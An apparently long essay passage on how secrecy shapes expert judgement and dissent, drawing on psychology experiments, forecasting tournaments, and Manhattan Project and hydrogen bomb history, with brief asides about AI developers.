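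Officials are sometimes right to discount an outsider's advice. A specialist on Vietnam might recommend a policy because she doesn't know about a secret negotiation, and an official who does can reasonably ignore the recommendation. But what she knows about Vietnamese villages is still true, and the official would be wrong to dismiss that too. We can't tell from Ellsberg's testimony how often officials make this mistake.

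### The same paper with a different label

In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), Travers, Van Boven and Judd tested whether people use secrecy as a rule of thumb for judging quality. In the first of their three experiments, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should try to stop Belarus selling fighter jets to Peru. The Lowy Institute explains that the State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it. The researchers told some participants that the State Department paper had been classified, and others that the National Security Council paper had been. Switching the label prevents a better-written paper from distorting the result. Richey (2013) reports in *Do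 Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* that participants rated the quality of the information at 7.46 on average when it was labelled secret and 6.93 when it was labelled public, on a scale from 1 to 11.

In the third experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, by Van Boven and Judd in The New York Times, reports that people who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate. They also thought the National Security Council had acted more wisely in relying on it. This result may matter more for oversight than the first two, because it suggests that the public or a legislature may trust a decision more if they later see the information behind it and know it was once secret.

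The effect in the second experiment was modest, since the difference of 0.53 points is about 5% of the scale's range. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, the difference would be about a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small. The experiments do not seem to have been large either. Richey reports a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of the information and ratings of the decision, with a p-value of 0.003, which implies about 50 participants if each contributed one pair of ratings.

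Richards Heuer, who wrote a well-known book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, objected in the comments on Richey's article that nobody had shown that preferring secret reports was a mistake, since they might be more accurate than newspaper stories. Another commenter replied that a rule of thumb can be useful most of the time and still fail when officials classify too much. Suppose 80% of carefully classified reports are accurate, compared with 60% of public ones. If officials also classify reports that are only as accurate as public ones, until these make up half of all secret reports, only 70% of secret reports will be accurate, and a reader who still expects 80% will be overconfident.

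Heuer's objection is right about the experiments, which show that the label changes people's opinions but not that it changes them too much. A 2021 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, does claim that US agencies strongly prefer classified sources and that this sometimes reduces accuracy.

Professionals may be less inclined to give information more weight because it is secret. van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, summarise two later tests. Pedersen and Jansen found that both students and professionals gave secret information more weight, but not on simpler problems. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, found no such effect among professional analysts. Those analysts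 also saw ratings of each source's reliability and each piece of information's credibility, so they had less need to guess its quality from its classification. It is therefore hard to tell whether their training or the ratings protected them.

### When each person holds a different fact

Compartmentalisation raises a different problem, because several people may each know only part of something that matters. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, problems in which the best option looks worse than another to every member of a group until they combine what they know.

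Suppose three advisers must choose between two weapon designs, A and B. All three know that B is cheaper and quicker to build. Each also knows one advantage of A, learned in their own compartment. If every advantage counts equally, they see this:

| | Advantages of A | Advantages of B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | More reliable in tests | Cheaper, quicker | B |
| Adviser 2 | Uses less scarce metal | Cheaper, quicker | B |
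| Adviser 3 | Safer to store | Cheaper, quicker | B |
| All three together | All three of the above | Cheaper, quicker | A |

The advisers meet, find that they agree, and choose B. Nobody has lied or reasoned badly. They would have discovered their mistake by going through everything they knew, but people who already agree have little reason to do that.

Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first experiment of this kind in 1985. Groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers scattered the information about his advantages among the members, fewer than a quarter did. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with information divided this way, known as a hidden profile, were eight times less likely to find the best answer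 than groups whose members all had full information.

Chance explains part of the result. Suppose that each person who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one of three advisers mentions a fact they all know is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The chance that a fact known to only one of them comes up is 40%. The chance that all three advantages of A come up is 0.4³, or about 6%, and it drops to zero if compartmentalisation rules forbid the advisers to mention them.

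Getting the facts into the discussion may not be enough. As *Quality of group decisions by board members* notes, groups tend to stay with the option that most members preferred beforehand. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, therefore argue that groups have to discuss information, and then process it, thoroughly and without bias. One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favourite. In the experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but their members got on worse. The paper warns that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. Secrecy also limits this remedy, because a devil's advocate can't raise a fact that nobody in the room is allowed to know.

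These experiments probably understate the problem in a secret programme, because the students were free to tell one another everything. But the students didn't know that each of them had different information, while people in a compartmentalised programme usually do. That could lead them to ask what they are missing, or to assume, sometimes wrongly, that somebody senior has put the pieces together. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, recalled in a 1971 discussion printed by The Harvard Crimson that he had to fight hard to find out about a top secret programme of electronic spying across Soviet borders.

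### Having to explain a judgement

Wiesner thought the bomber gap would never have arisen if intelligence analysts had had to defend the basis of their estimates to sceptics. George Kistiakowsky, who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, said the same of the missile gap. The experimental evidence on whether having to defend a judgement improves it is more mixed.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that expecting to justify a judgement makes people more self-critical only in fairly special circumstances. People have to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be questioned, and they must not know what the audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached the judgement rather than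 whether the outcome was good.

In other circumstances, accountability can make thinking worse. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for better ways to defend what they said. Extra effort can also make judgement worse. In one experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, participants who expected to justify their predictions of students' grades paid more attention to irrelevant details about the students.

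An Air Force analyst who answered only to Air Force commanders knew his audience's views well. But a public hearing before senators who had already made up their minds about the Soviet threat would have had the same fault. Advisers may also be franker in private, as in a confidential cabinet meeting, and War on the Rocks' *The Blessings of Secrecy* defends secrecy partly for that reason. So the research gives little reason to prefer openness in general. It does suggest that a secret programme should tell its analysts at the start that informed people outside their chain of command will question them, and should choose questioners whose conclusions the analysts can't predict. The questioners will need clearances, so the programme's managers must not be able to keep them out.

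### Groupthink and its critics

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis offered a broader explanation of why clever people make bad decisions. He thought members of a close-knit group may value agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives, suppress their doubts and mistake silence for consent. He expected this to happen most often when the group was insulated from outside experts, had a leader who made his preference known, and was under stress.

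His best-known case was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Secrecy insulated the planners from outside review. Roger Hilsman, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, learned of the plan and asked to have his Cuba experts study it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because so few people were allowed to know about it, although American newspapers had already reported that Cuban exiles were training for an invasion. The CIA officers who designed the operation were therefore also the main judges of whether it would work.

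Later researchers were more sceptical of groupthink as a general theory. Janis had chosen most of his cases because they were famous failures, so he faced the same objection as Belfield. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued in 1993 that experiments had given little support to the full theory. In 1998, Roderick Kramer used newly released records to argue that Kennedy's political calculations explained the Bay of Pigs better than pressure to agree did.

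Janis's claim about insulation has better support than his claim about cohesiveness. In 1992, Tetlock and several colleagues compared accounts of a dozen government decisions. They found that faults in how a group was organised, which on Janis's list include insulation, predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesiveness and stress did not. Insulation also describes RAND's situation better, because encouraging people to speak up would not have given the analysts the lower missile estimates.

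### Forecasters with and without clearances

If secret information improves judgement, people who have it should make better forecasts. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04 on that question, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16.

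From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a public forecasting tournament on world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers without access to secrets. Meanwhile, cleared government employees forecast many of the same events on a classified prediction market, where participants trade on their predictions. In 2013 the journalist David Ignatius reported that the project's best volunteers, known as superforecasters, had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read secret data.

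That figure doesn't prove that clearances are useless, though many people have repeated it as proof. In a 2015 working paper, Goldstein and colleagues compared the two groups and found that the project's best method had error scores roughly a third lower than the classified market's. That method pooled the volunteers' probabilities and gave more weight to people with good records. The volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the classified one, so much of the gap seems to have come from how the forecasts were combined.

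Even a tie counts against the idea that secrets give a large advantage. But the volunteers had chosen to spend their spare time forecasting, while the classified market had little trading and its users had other jobs. The organisers also needed questions with outcomes that everyone could check in public, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date, and newspapers cover such events well. Secret information should help much more with a question like how many missiles a country has hidden, as satellite photographs did in 1961.

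Stastny and Lehner found in 2018 that the classified market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Mandel (2019) thought readers should be "somewhat skeptical" of this result, although he had criticised traditional analysis and recommended tools like prediction markets. One difficulty is that the reports rarely gave numerical probabilities on the exact questions, so other analysts had to infer the probabilities from the text. In any case, people with clearances produced both sets of forecasts, so the comparison can't show how clearances affect accuracy.

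Analysts with security clearances can forecast well. In 2014, Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very accurate and, if anything, too cautious. This would be hard to reconcile with Ellsberg's warning if it applied to everyone with a clearance, but he was describing senior officials who had just acquired a great many secrets. They may behave differently from analysts who handle secrets every day and specialise in one subject.

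### Which study would tell

In most of these experiments, students and volunteers with nothing to lose judged an unfamiliar subject once, for perhaps an hour. Weapons and AI experts know their subject, work with the same colleagues for years and may owe their careers to the programme. Their expertise should make them better at judging a document on its merits, but career pressures could make them worse at admitting an error. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how strong the secrecy heuristic is in a weapons laboratory. The hidden-profile result is more likely to apply there, because it depends on who has which facts, which the rules of a secret programme determine.

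Unlike readers of an intelligence report, AI experts with access to a secret model can check a colleague's claim about it by running the model. Experts without access, including outside researchers and staff on other teams, have to rely on what the company tells them.

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to rate information from sources of varying reliability. Labelling the information secret or public in such a task would test the secrecy heuristic properly, especially if half of each group did not see the reliability ratings.

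Testing Ellsberg's warning would mean following the same people over time. Government employees often wait months for a clearance, so researchers could compare those who have just received one with similar colleagues who are still waiting. Each would make a forecast, read advice from a specialist without a clearance, and then make a final forecast. The weight they gave the advice is:

weight = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (advice − first forecast)

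Someone who starts with an estimate of 70%, hears a specialist say 30% and moves to 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. If Ellsberg was right, this weight should fall soon after people receive security clearances and recover after two or three years.

Newly cleared people might have good secret reasons to ignore the specialist, so a fall in how much they followed the specialist's advice would not alone prove that their judgement had got worse. The researchers would also need some questions on which the classified files contained nothing useful. If newly cleared people ignored good advice on those questions too, and their Brier scores were worse than those of colleagues still waiting for clearance, the clearance itself would have harmed their judgement. An AI developer could run a similar test with staff who are about to gain access to an unreleased model, asking them how it will perform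 in safety tests and giving them advice from outside researchers.

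## Did secrecy silence dissenting scientists?

Secrecy can easily explain why a scientist's objection never reached the country's leaders, or reached them too late to matter, but it doesn't explain why a president who heard an objection rejected it. Between 1944 and 1954, American nuclear scientists were sometimes unheard and sometimes heard and overruled. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the most famous of them, was later punished for advice that the government had already rejected.

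### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team under James Chadwick. He had worked on the bomb only because he feared that Germany would build one. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, describes a dinner at Chadwick's house in March 1944 at which General Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally, since thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. Conversations with Niels Bohr about a future arms race added to his unease.

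Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalled Groves calling this one purpose of the project. The Department of Energy's *JOSEPH ROTBLAT* quotes him recalling it as the "whole purpose". The remark is plausible in either form, because Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy.

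Rotblat stayed at Los Alamos after the dinner, and asked to leave in the autumn, after Chadwick told him that Germany was not working on a bomb. Rotblat said in 1989 that Chadwick saw high-level intelligence that other people there did not, though one of Belfield's readers thought that everyone had the same information. In a comment on Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Groves's biographer Robert Norris wrote that Groves tried to limit the news about Germany so that the scientists would keep working.

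When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, Captain Peer de Silva, showed Chadwick a thick file that portrayed Rotblat as a Soviet spy. He supposedly planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule, and agents had made up conversations between him and the woman. They had included dates, so he could easily prove the reports false. De Silva conceded that the file was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

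Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A few days earlier, Chadwick had helped him put a box of research notes and letters on the train from Washington to New York, and it was missing when he arrived. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* mentions a suspicion that de Silva took it, but gives no proof. The file accusing Rotblat of spying had been discredited, but according to the Nuclear Museum, the United States still refused to let him back in until 1964 because of the accusation.

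Belfield, quoting Ellsberg, says that officials silenced Rotblat "by threat of deportation". Rotblat mentions no such threat in the 1985 extract or the 1989 interview, and it would have been an odd threat to make to a foreigner who was asking to leave. A 2005 article in the New York Review of Books, based on e-mails with Rotblat, says instead that security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues his reasons. That is more believable, but the claim appeared sixty years after the event and his earlier accounts leave it out. The order to keep quiet is much better supported, because it appears in all of these accounts.

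Rotblat's motives may have been less simple than the usual story suggests. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) warned readers that he had left out personal matters that were not unimportant. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues he was pushed out. The United States and Britain were quarrelling over French scientists on the project who wanted to go home and see Frédéric Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing the non-British members of his team. But the quarrel surfaced in December, and the Department of Energy dates Rotblat's request to leave to November, so it probably didn't prompt the request, though it may have made Chadwick more willing to let him go.

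The order that Rotblat keep silent about his reasons for leaving probably prevented a discussion rather than many resignations. He thought most of his fellow scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how their work was used. Among the minority who had scruples, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared for their careers. An open resignation might have encouraged some of this last group, but they were a minority even among those with scruples. Some AI developers have since used contracts to seek similar silence from departing staff.

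### The Franck Report

By the spring of 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on producing plutonium, and its scientists had more time than those at Los Alamos to think about what would come next. Leo Szilard tried to reach the president, but the White House sent him to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. On 28 May Szilard and two colleagues visited Byrnes at home in South Carolina. Szilard warned Byrnes about an arms race. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage. The meeting went badly, but Szilard had put his case to one of Truman's closest advisers ten weeks before Hiroshima.

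Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, had meanwhile set up committees to consider the future of atomic energy. James Franck chaired the one on social and political questions. Its seven members, including Szilard, finished their report on 11 June.

Franck's committee argued that the United States could not stay ahead for long by keeping secrets, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts and could build bombs within a few years. American cities would then be safe only if countries agreed to control the weapon. Such an agreement would require trust, which a surprise attack on Japan would damage. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might then use the bomb if the United Nations and the American public approved.

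Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Compton left it at Stimson's office with a covering note pointing out that the committee had not discussed the lives that using the bomb might save.

The report came after the Interim Committee had already advised on using the bomb. Stimson had set up this small group of officials and advisers to recommend policy on the bomb, and on 1 June it advised using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Its scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, then considered whether a demonstration might work instead. On 16 June the four replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

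Officials considered and rejected the main idea in the Franck Report, but it is much less clear that Stimson or Truman ever read the argument behind it. The public could read most of the report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1946.

### The Chicago poll

On 12 July Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, polled 150 of its scientists at Compton's request. They chose among five options:

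| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
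| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides can cite this result, because only 19 people (13%) wanted to rule out using the bomb in the war, but 127 (85%) preferred an alternative to using it immediately in the most effective way.

The poll's most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean attacking a remote base or destroying one city and then offering peace. Compton reported that he preferred this option too, and that informed people elsewhere generally did. Some of the scientists who voted for it may have thought they were asking for something much milder than Hiroshima. The scientists had answered quickly, without a general discussion beforehand, so the poll is weak evidence of what they would have thought after arguing it through.

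### Where Szilard's petition stopped

Szilard began circulating a petition to Truman in early July and revised it after some colleagues found the first version too strong. The final version asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The signers feared that an arms race would leave cities everywhere "in continuous danger of sudden annihilation".

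Szilard also sent copies of the petition to Los Alamos, where he hoped Edward Teller would help circulate it. Teller declined in a letter, in which he also asked for less secrecy about the broad issues. He later said Oppenheimer had persuaded him not to circulate the petition. The people who knew most about the bomb therefore had little chance to sign.

The signed petition moved through the project as follows:

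| Date in 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Szilard and 69 colleagues had signed the final version. |
| 19 July | Szilard gave it to Compton, in an envelope addressed to the president. |
| 24 July | Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, with the poll results and other statements from staff. |
| 25 July | Nichols forwarded the papers to Groves. |
| 1 August | Groves sent them to Stimson's office, where officials filed them. |
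| 6 August | The United States bombed Hiroshima. |

Belfield says that Byrnes kept the petition from Truman, but these dates suggest that Groves and Stimson's office did. Byrnes had rejected Szilard's arguments in person two months earlier, which may be why he got the blame.

Szilard had asked for the petition to go through official channels, and each person in the chain eventually passed it on until it reached Stimson's staff. Gordon Arneson, who had been the Interim Committee's secretary, explained in 1946 that sending it to the White House had seemed pointless because the proper authorities had already settled the question and Truman was abroad. The second reason is weak, because Truman was at the Potsdam conference in Germany and received coded messages about the bomb from Washington throughout.

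The first reason is stronger. The order to bomb Japan went out on 25 July, the same day that Nichols sent the papers to Groves. Truman could still have cancelled it, but he would have read the petition after making up his mind. On 26 July the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which warned Japan to surrender. Ord points out that it did not mention a new kind of weapon, so Japan's leaders could not make the informed choice that Szilard had wanted to give them.

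The Army's behaviour after the bombing is harder to defend. In August 1945, when Szilard wanted to publish the petition, security officers classified it as secret and warned him that releasing it would break his obligations to the project. By then the bomb was public knowledge, and the Smyth Report had described the physics behind it. The petition contained no technical details that could have helped a bomb-maker, so classifying it mainly hid the fact that scientists on the project had objected.

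The government began declassifying the versions of the petition in 1957 and had released all of them, with the related letters, by 1961. The full text first appeared in a book in 1963. That year, a New Zealand newspaper ran an article about Szilard's quarrel with Groves under the headline *SECRET REVEALED AFTER 18 YEARS*.

### The closed debate over the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), wanted the United States to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon, then often called the Super, would use an atomic explosion to make light atoms fuse, and its power would have no obvious limit.

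The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. The committee met from 28 to 30 October, and all eight members present opposed a crash programme. Their reasons were partly technical, partly military and partly moral:

- Nobody knew whether the existing design would work. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years.
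- The design might need large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors produce. A neutron in a reactor can make one atom of tritium or one of plutonium, but the plutonium atom weighs about eighty times as much. Every kilogram of tritium would therefore cost roughly 80 kilograms of plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs.
- Very few military targets were large enough to need such a weapon, so its main use would be against cities. Six members wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it.

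Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate statement. They called the weapon evil in any light and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. They thought that existing methods would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, and that the American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate response.

The committee also recommended declassifying enough about the Super to allow a public statement of policy, but Truman didn't follow this recommendation. Most Americans who heard about the weapon that autumn did so because Senator Edwin Johnson had mentioned it on television by mistake. Truman then tried to stop further leaks, and the argument continued among perhaps a hundred people.

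Within that group, the opponents got a proper hearing. The AEC's five commissioners divided three to two against a crash programme and reported to Truman. He sought advice from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and AEC chairman David Lilienthal, who met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. Lilienthal explained his objections, but Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. Truman announced the decision the same day.

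Truman overruled these scientists, and there is little sign that more openness would have changed his mind. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and most Americans seem to have supported the decision once they heard of it. But secrecy limited how well anyone could test the arguments. Outside physicists could not examine the doubtful design, and voters could not ask whether making tritium was worth producing less plutonium.

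The committee's technical doubts about the original design, which Oppenheimer later called "a tortured thing", turned out to be sound. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing the work. The United States tested a device based on the new design in November 1952, sooner than the committee had expected. It is unclear what a crash programme could have achieved before that design existed, which weakens the case that the advisers delayed the weapon.

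### Speaking out after Truman's decision

Oppenheimer later testified that Acheson had asked him and James Conant, another committee member, not to resign or make public statements. They did neither. But on 4 February 1950 twelve physicists outside the committee, among them Hans Bethe, publicly asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first.

Bethe also wrote an article on the weapon for the April issue of *Scientific American*. Printing had begun when the AEC objected to several technical passages. The magazine removed them, and an AEC officer supervised the burning of about 3,000 printed copies. Bethe and the publisher, Gerard Piel, said the information was already public.

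The AEC did not silence Bethe, since the magazine still printed his moral and political case against the bomb. But it made writing about the subject riskier for scientists with secret knowledge, who could not easily tell which publicly known facts they could repeat, even though other scientists could discuss those facts freely. If officials treat a familiar fact as more sensitive when an expert states it, the people best qualified to explain a weapon have the most reason to avoid the subject.

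Daniel Ellsberg's father, a structural engineer, resigned in 1949 from a job connected with the hydrogen bomb because he didn't want to help build it. According to *The Nuclear Worrier*, a review of Ellsberg's memoir, he didn't tell his son about this until 1978. When Ellsberg asked why he had never mentioned it, his father replied, "You weren't cleared." By then Ellsberg had spent years on secret nuclear work himself and become famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers.

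### How Oppenheimer lost his clearance

During the war, Groves cleared people he needed, even if he doubted their loyalty. In November 1946, as he prepared to hand the project to the AEC, he told Lilienthal that he now saw no reason to keep people with "derogatory information" in their files. Lilienthal replied that Groves had kept many of them on long after Hiroshima, so he evidently hadn't thought them a critical danger. Wellerstein thinks each man was trying to make sure the other would take the blame if something went wrong. He suggests that Groves probably had people like Szilard in mind, though apparently not Oppenheimer.

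The case against Oppenheimer began in November 1953, when William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. In December Nichols, by then the AEC's general manager, sent him a list of 24 charges. Most were about his Communist friends, relatives and donations before and during the war. Officials had known about most of this for years. The last charge was about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

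A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in private from 12 April to 6 May 1954. He admitted at the hearing that when he told security officers in 1943 about a possible Soviet approach to scientists, he had invented parts of the story to protect a friend, Haakon Chevalier. An official who worried only about security could reasonably have counted this against him.

The procedure was still unfair. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and reported his conversations with his lawyers to the AEC. Secrecy also kept evidence from the defence. The AEC's lawyer had a clearance and could use secret documents, while Oppenheimer's lead lawyer had no clearance and sometimes had to leave the room.

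Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime science, told the board that people could read the charge about the hydrogen bomb as putting a man on trial for expressing strong opinions. But Groves, who had cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, testified that he would not do so under the Atomic Energy Act. He understood the law to mean that even a modest chance of danger was enough reason to refuse, however useful the person might be.

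The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, although it found him loyal and discreet with secrets. The majority called his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme disturbing, and thought the work would have started sooner if he had supported it enthusiastically. This made a lack of enthusiasm a reason for exclusion, which went well beyond asking an adviser to keep secrets and obey a decision.

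On 29 June the AEC confirmed the result by four votes to one. Strauss, who had become its chairman, wrote for the majority that Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb had played no part in the decision. He based it on "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations. Henry Smyth, who had written the Smyth Report, dissented.

Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to end the next day, so the AEC could have stopped asking for his advice by letting it run out. Instead it revoked his clearance, which made it harder for other parts of the government to consult him and showed every scientist with a clearance what might happen to an adviser who fell out with those in power. It is hard to measure how many kept quiet as a result, because people who decide not to object leave few records.

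The government was also selective about what it kept secret. Officials had told witnesses that their testimony would be confidential, but in June 1954 the AEC published almost a thousand pages of it, with cuts. The public learned much about the hydrogen bomb debate, along with embarrassing details of Oppenheimer's private life. The Department of Energy released the deleted passages only in 2014, and several historians thought they strengthened his defence.

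In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the AEC's decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. She did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance, so some questions about his conduct remain open.

### Would leaders have decided differently?

Most scientists on the Manhattan Project did not protest. CERN Courier notes that few laboratory workers questioned whether to carry on, even though Germany was close to defeat and Japan was known to lack the resources for a bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), Groves and Oppenheimer eventually wanted to use the bomb, and many scientists shared Oppenheimer's view. Some Chicago staff wrote to Compton in support of using it.

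Most of the project's workers did not know what they were making, so their silence is not evidence of support. The Los Alamos scientists did know, so their willingness to continue is better evidence of agreement, although the petition never circulated properly there.

Dissenters with access to senior officials did not do much better than those without it. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, sat on the Interim Committee and at first went along with its advice. On 27 June 1945 he wrote that the United States should give Japan a few days' warning and some information about the bomb. His memorandum reached Stimson, but the plan did not change. It is therefore doubtful that Szilard's petition, which asked for something similar, would have succeeded even if Truman had read it on 19 July.

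Truman might have reacted differently to seventy scientists who had helped to make the weapon than to one naval official, and he might have asked why they were worried. He had a right to know about their objection before he decided, and Groves and Stimson's staff kept it from him, even if he would have refused their request anyway.

Secrecy also weakened the advice that leaders did accept. Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that his scientific panel "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan. Its members did not know whether Japan might be made to surrender by other means or whether an invasion was inevitable. Meanwhile, senior officials were reading intercepted Japanese messages. Some suggested that Japan was looking for a way to end the war, while others showed it strengthening its defences against an invasion.

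With that information, the panel might have recommended a warning or supported the bombing with more confidence. Its four distinguished physicists told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use, although they could judge only whether a technical demonstration would be convincing. They acknowledged that they had no special competence in political and military questions, but Stimson still cited their conclusion in 1947 when he publicly defended the decision to use the bomb.

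## Does secrecy protect failing or harmful programmes?

A programme can go wrong even if its leaders have judged their rival correctly and nobody has silenced its critics. Its factories may be dangerous, it may harm patients, or its weapon may not work. Secrecy makes such faults harder to find when it keeps the evidence from people who would recognise them. But managers also hide faults in programmes that aren't secret, so we need to ask in each case how much the secrecy rules helped to hide them.

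### The uranium at Oak Ridge

Most people at the Oak Ridge uranium plants in Tennessee did not know what they were making. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, a chemist there had to call uranium "Tuballoy" under threat of imprisonment.

In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman describes how this nearly led to an explosion at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos had sent the plant instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the staff kept getting it wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, although the Army wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. At the plant he saw workers wheeling along a tank of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said yes. They were astonished when he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

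Army officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that a chain reaction can start with far less uranium when it is in water, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. Feynman put the amount at less than a hundredth. On modern figures it is about a sixtieth, since a bare metal sphere needs around 50 kilograms and a solution can need as little as 0.8. The solution would not explode like a bomb, but the burst of radiation could kill anyone nearby.

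Two groups at Los Alamos worked out how much uranium the Oak Ridge plant could safely keep together, and Feynman took the results there. He found that the storage was more dangerous than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed another stack on the other side of the wall. The simple remedies were to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and to keep the boxes further apart.

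A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant's staff these safety rules without the reasons. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the reasons. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Once the engineers knew the physics, they made their own calculations and redesigned the plant so that uranium would not build up if a single valve stuck.

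*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, supports the setting of this story. It describes the laboratory's isolation from other sites as a basic policy and says that staff got the contacts they needed "only after the most earnest representations". The laboratory's governing board had asked for a permanent representative at Oak Ridge, and in November 1943 officials agreed to let Oppenheimer visit the plants. The story's physics is not in doubt either, because in May 1944 a small Los Alamos reactor called the Water Boiler started a chain reaction with less than 600 grams of uranium-235 in solution.

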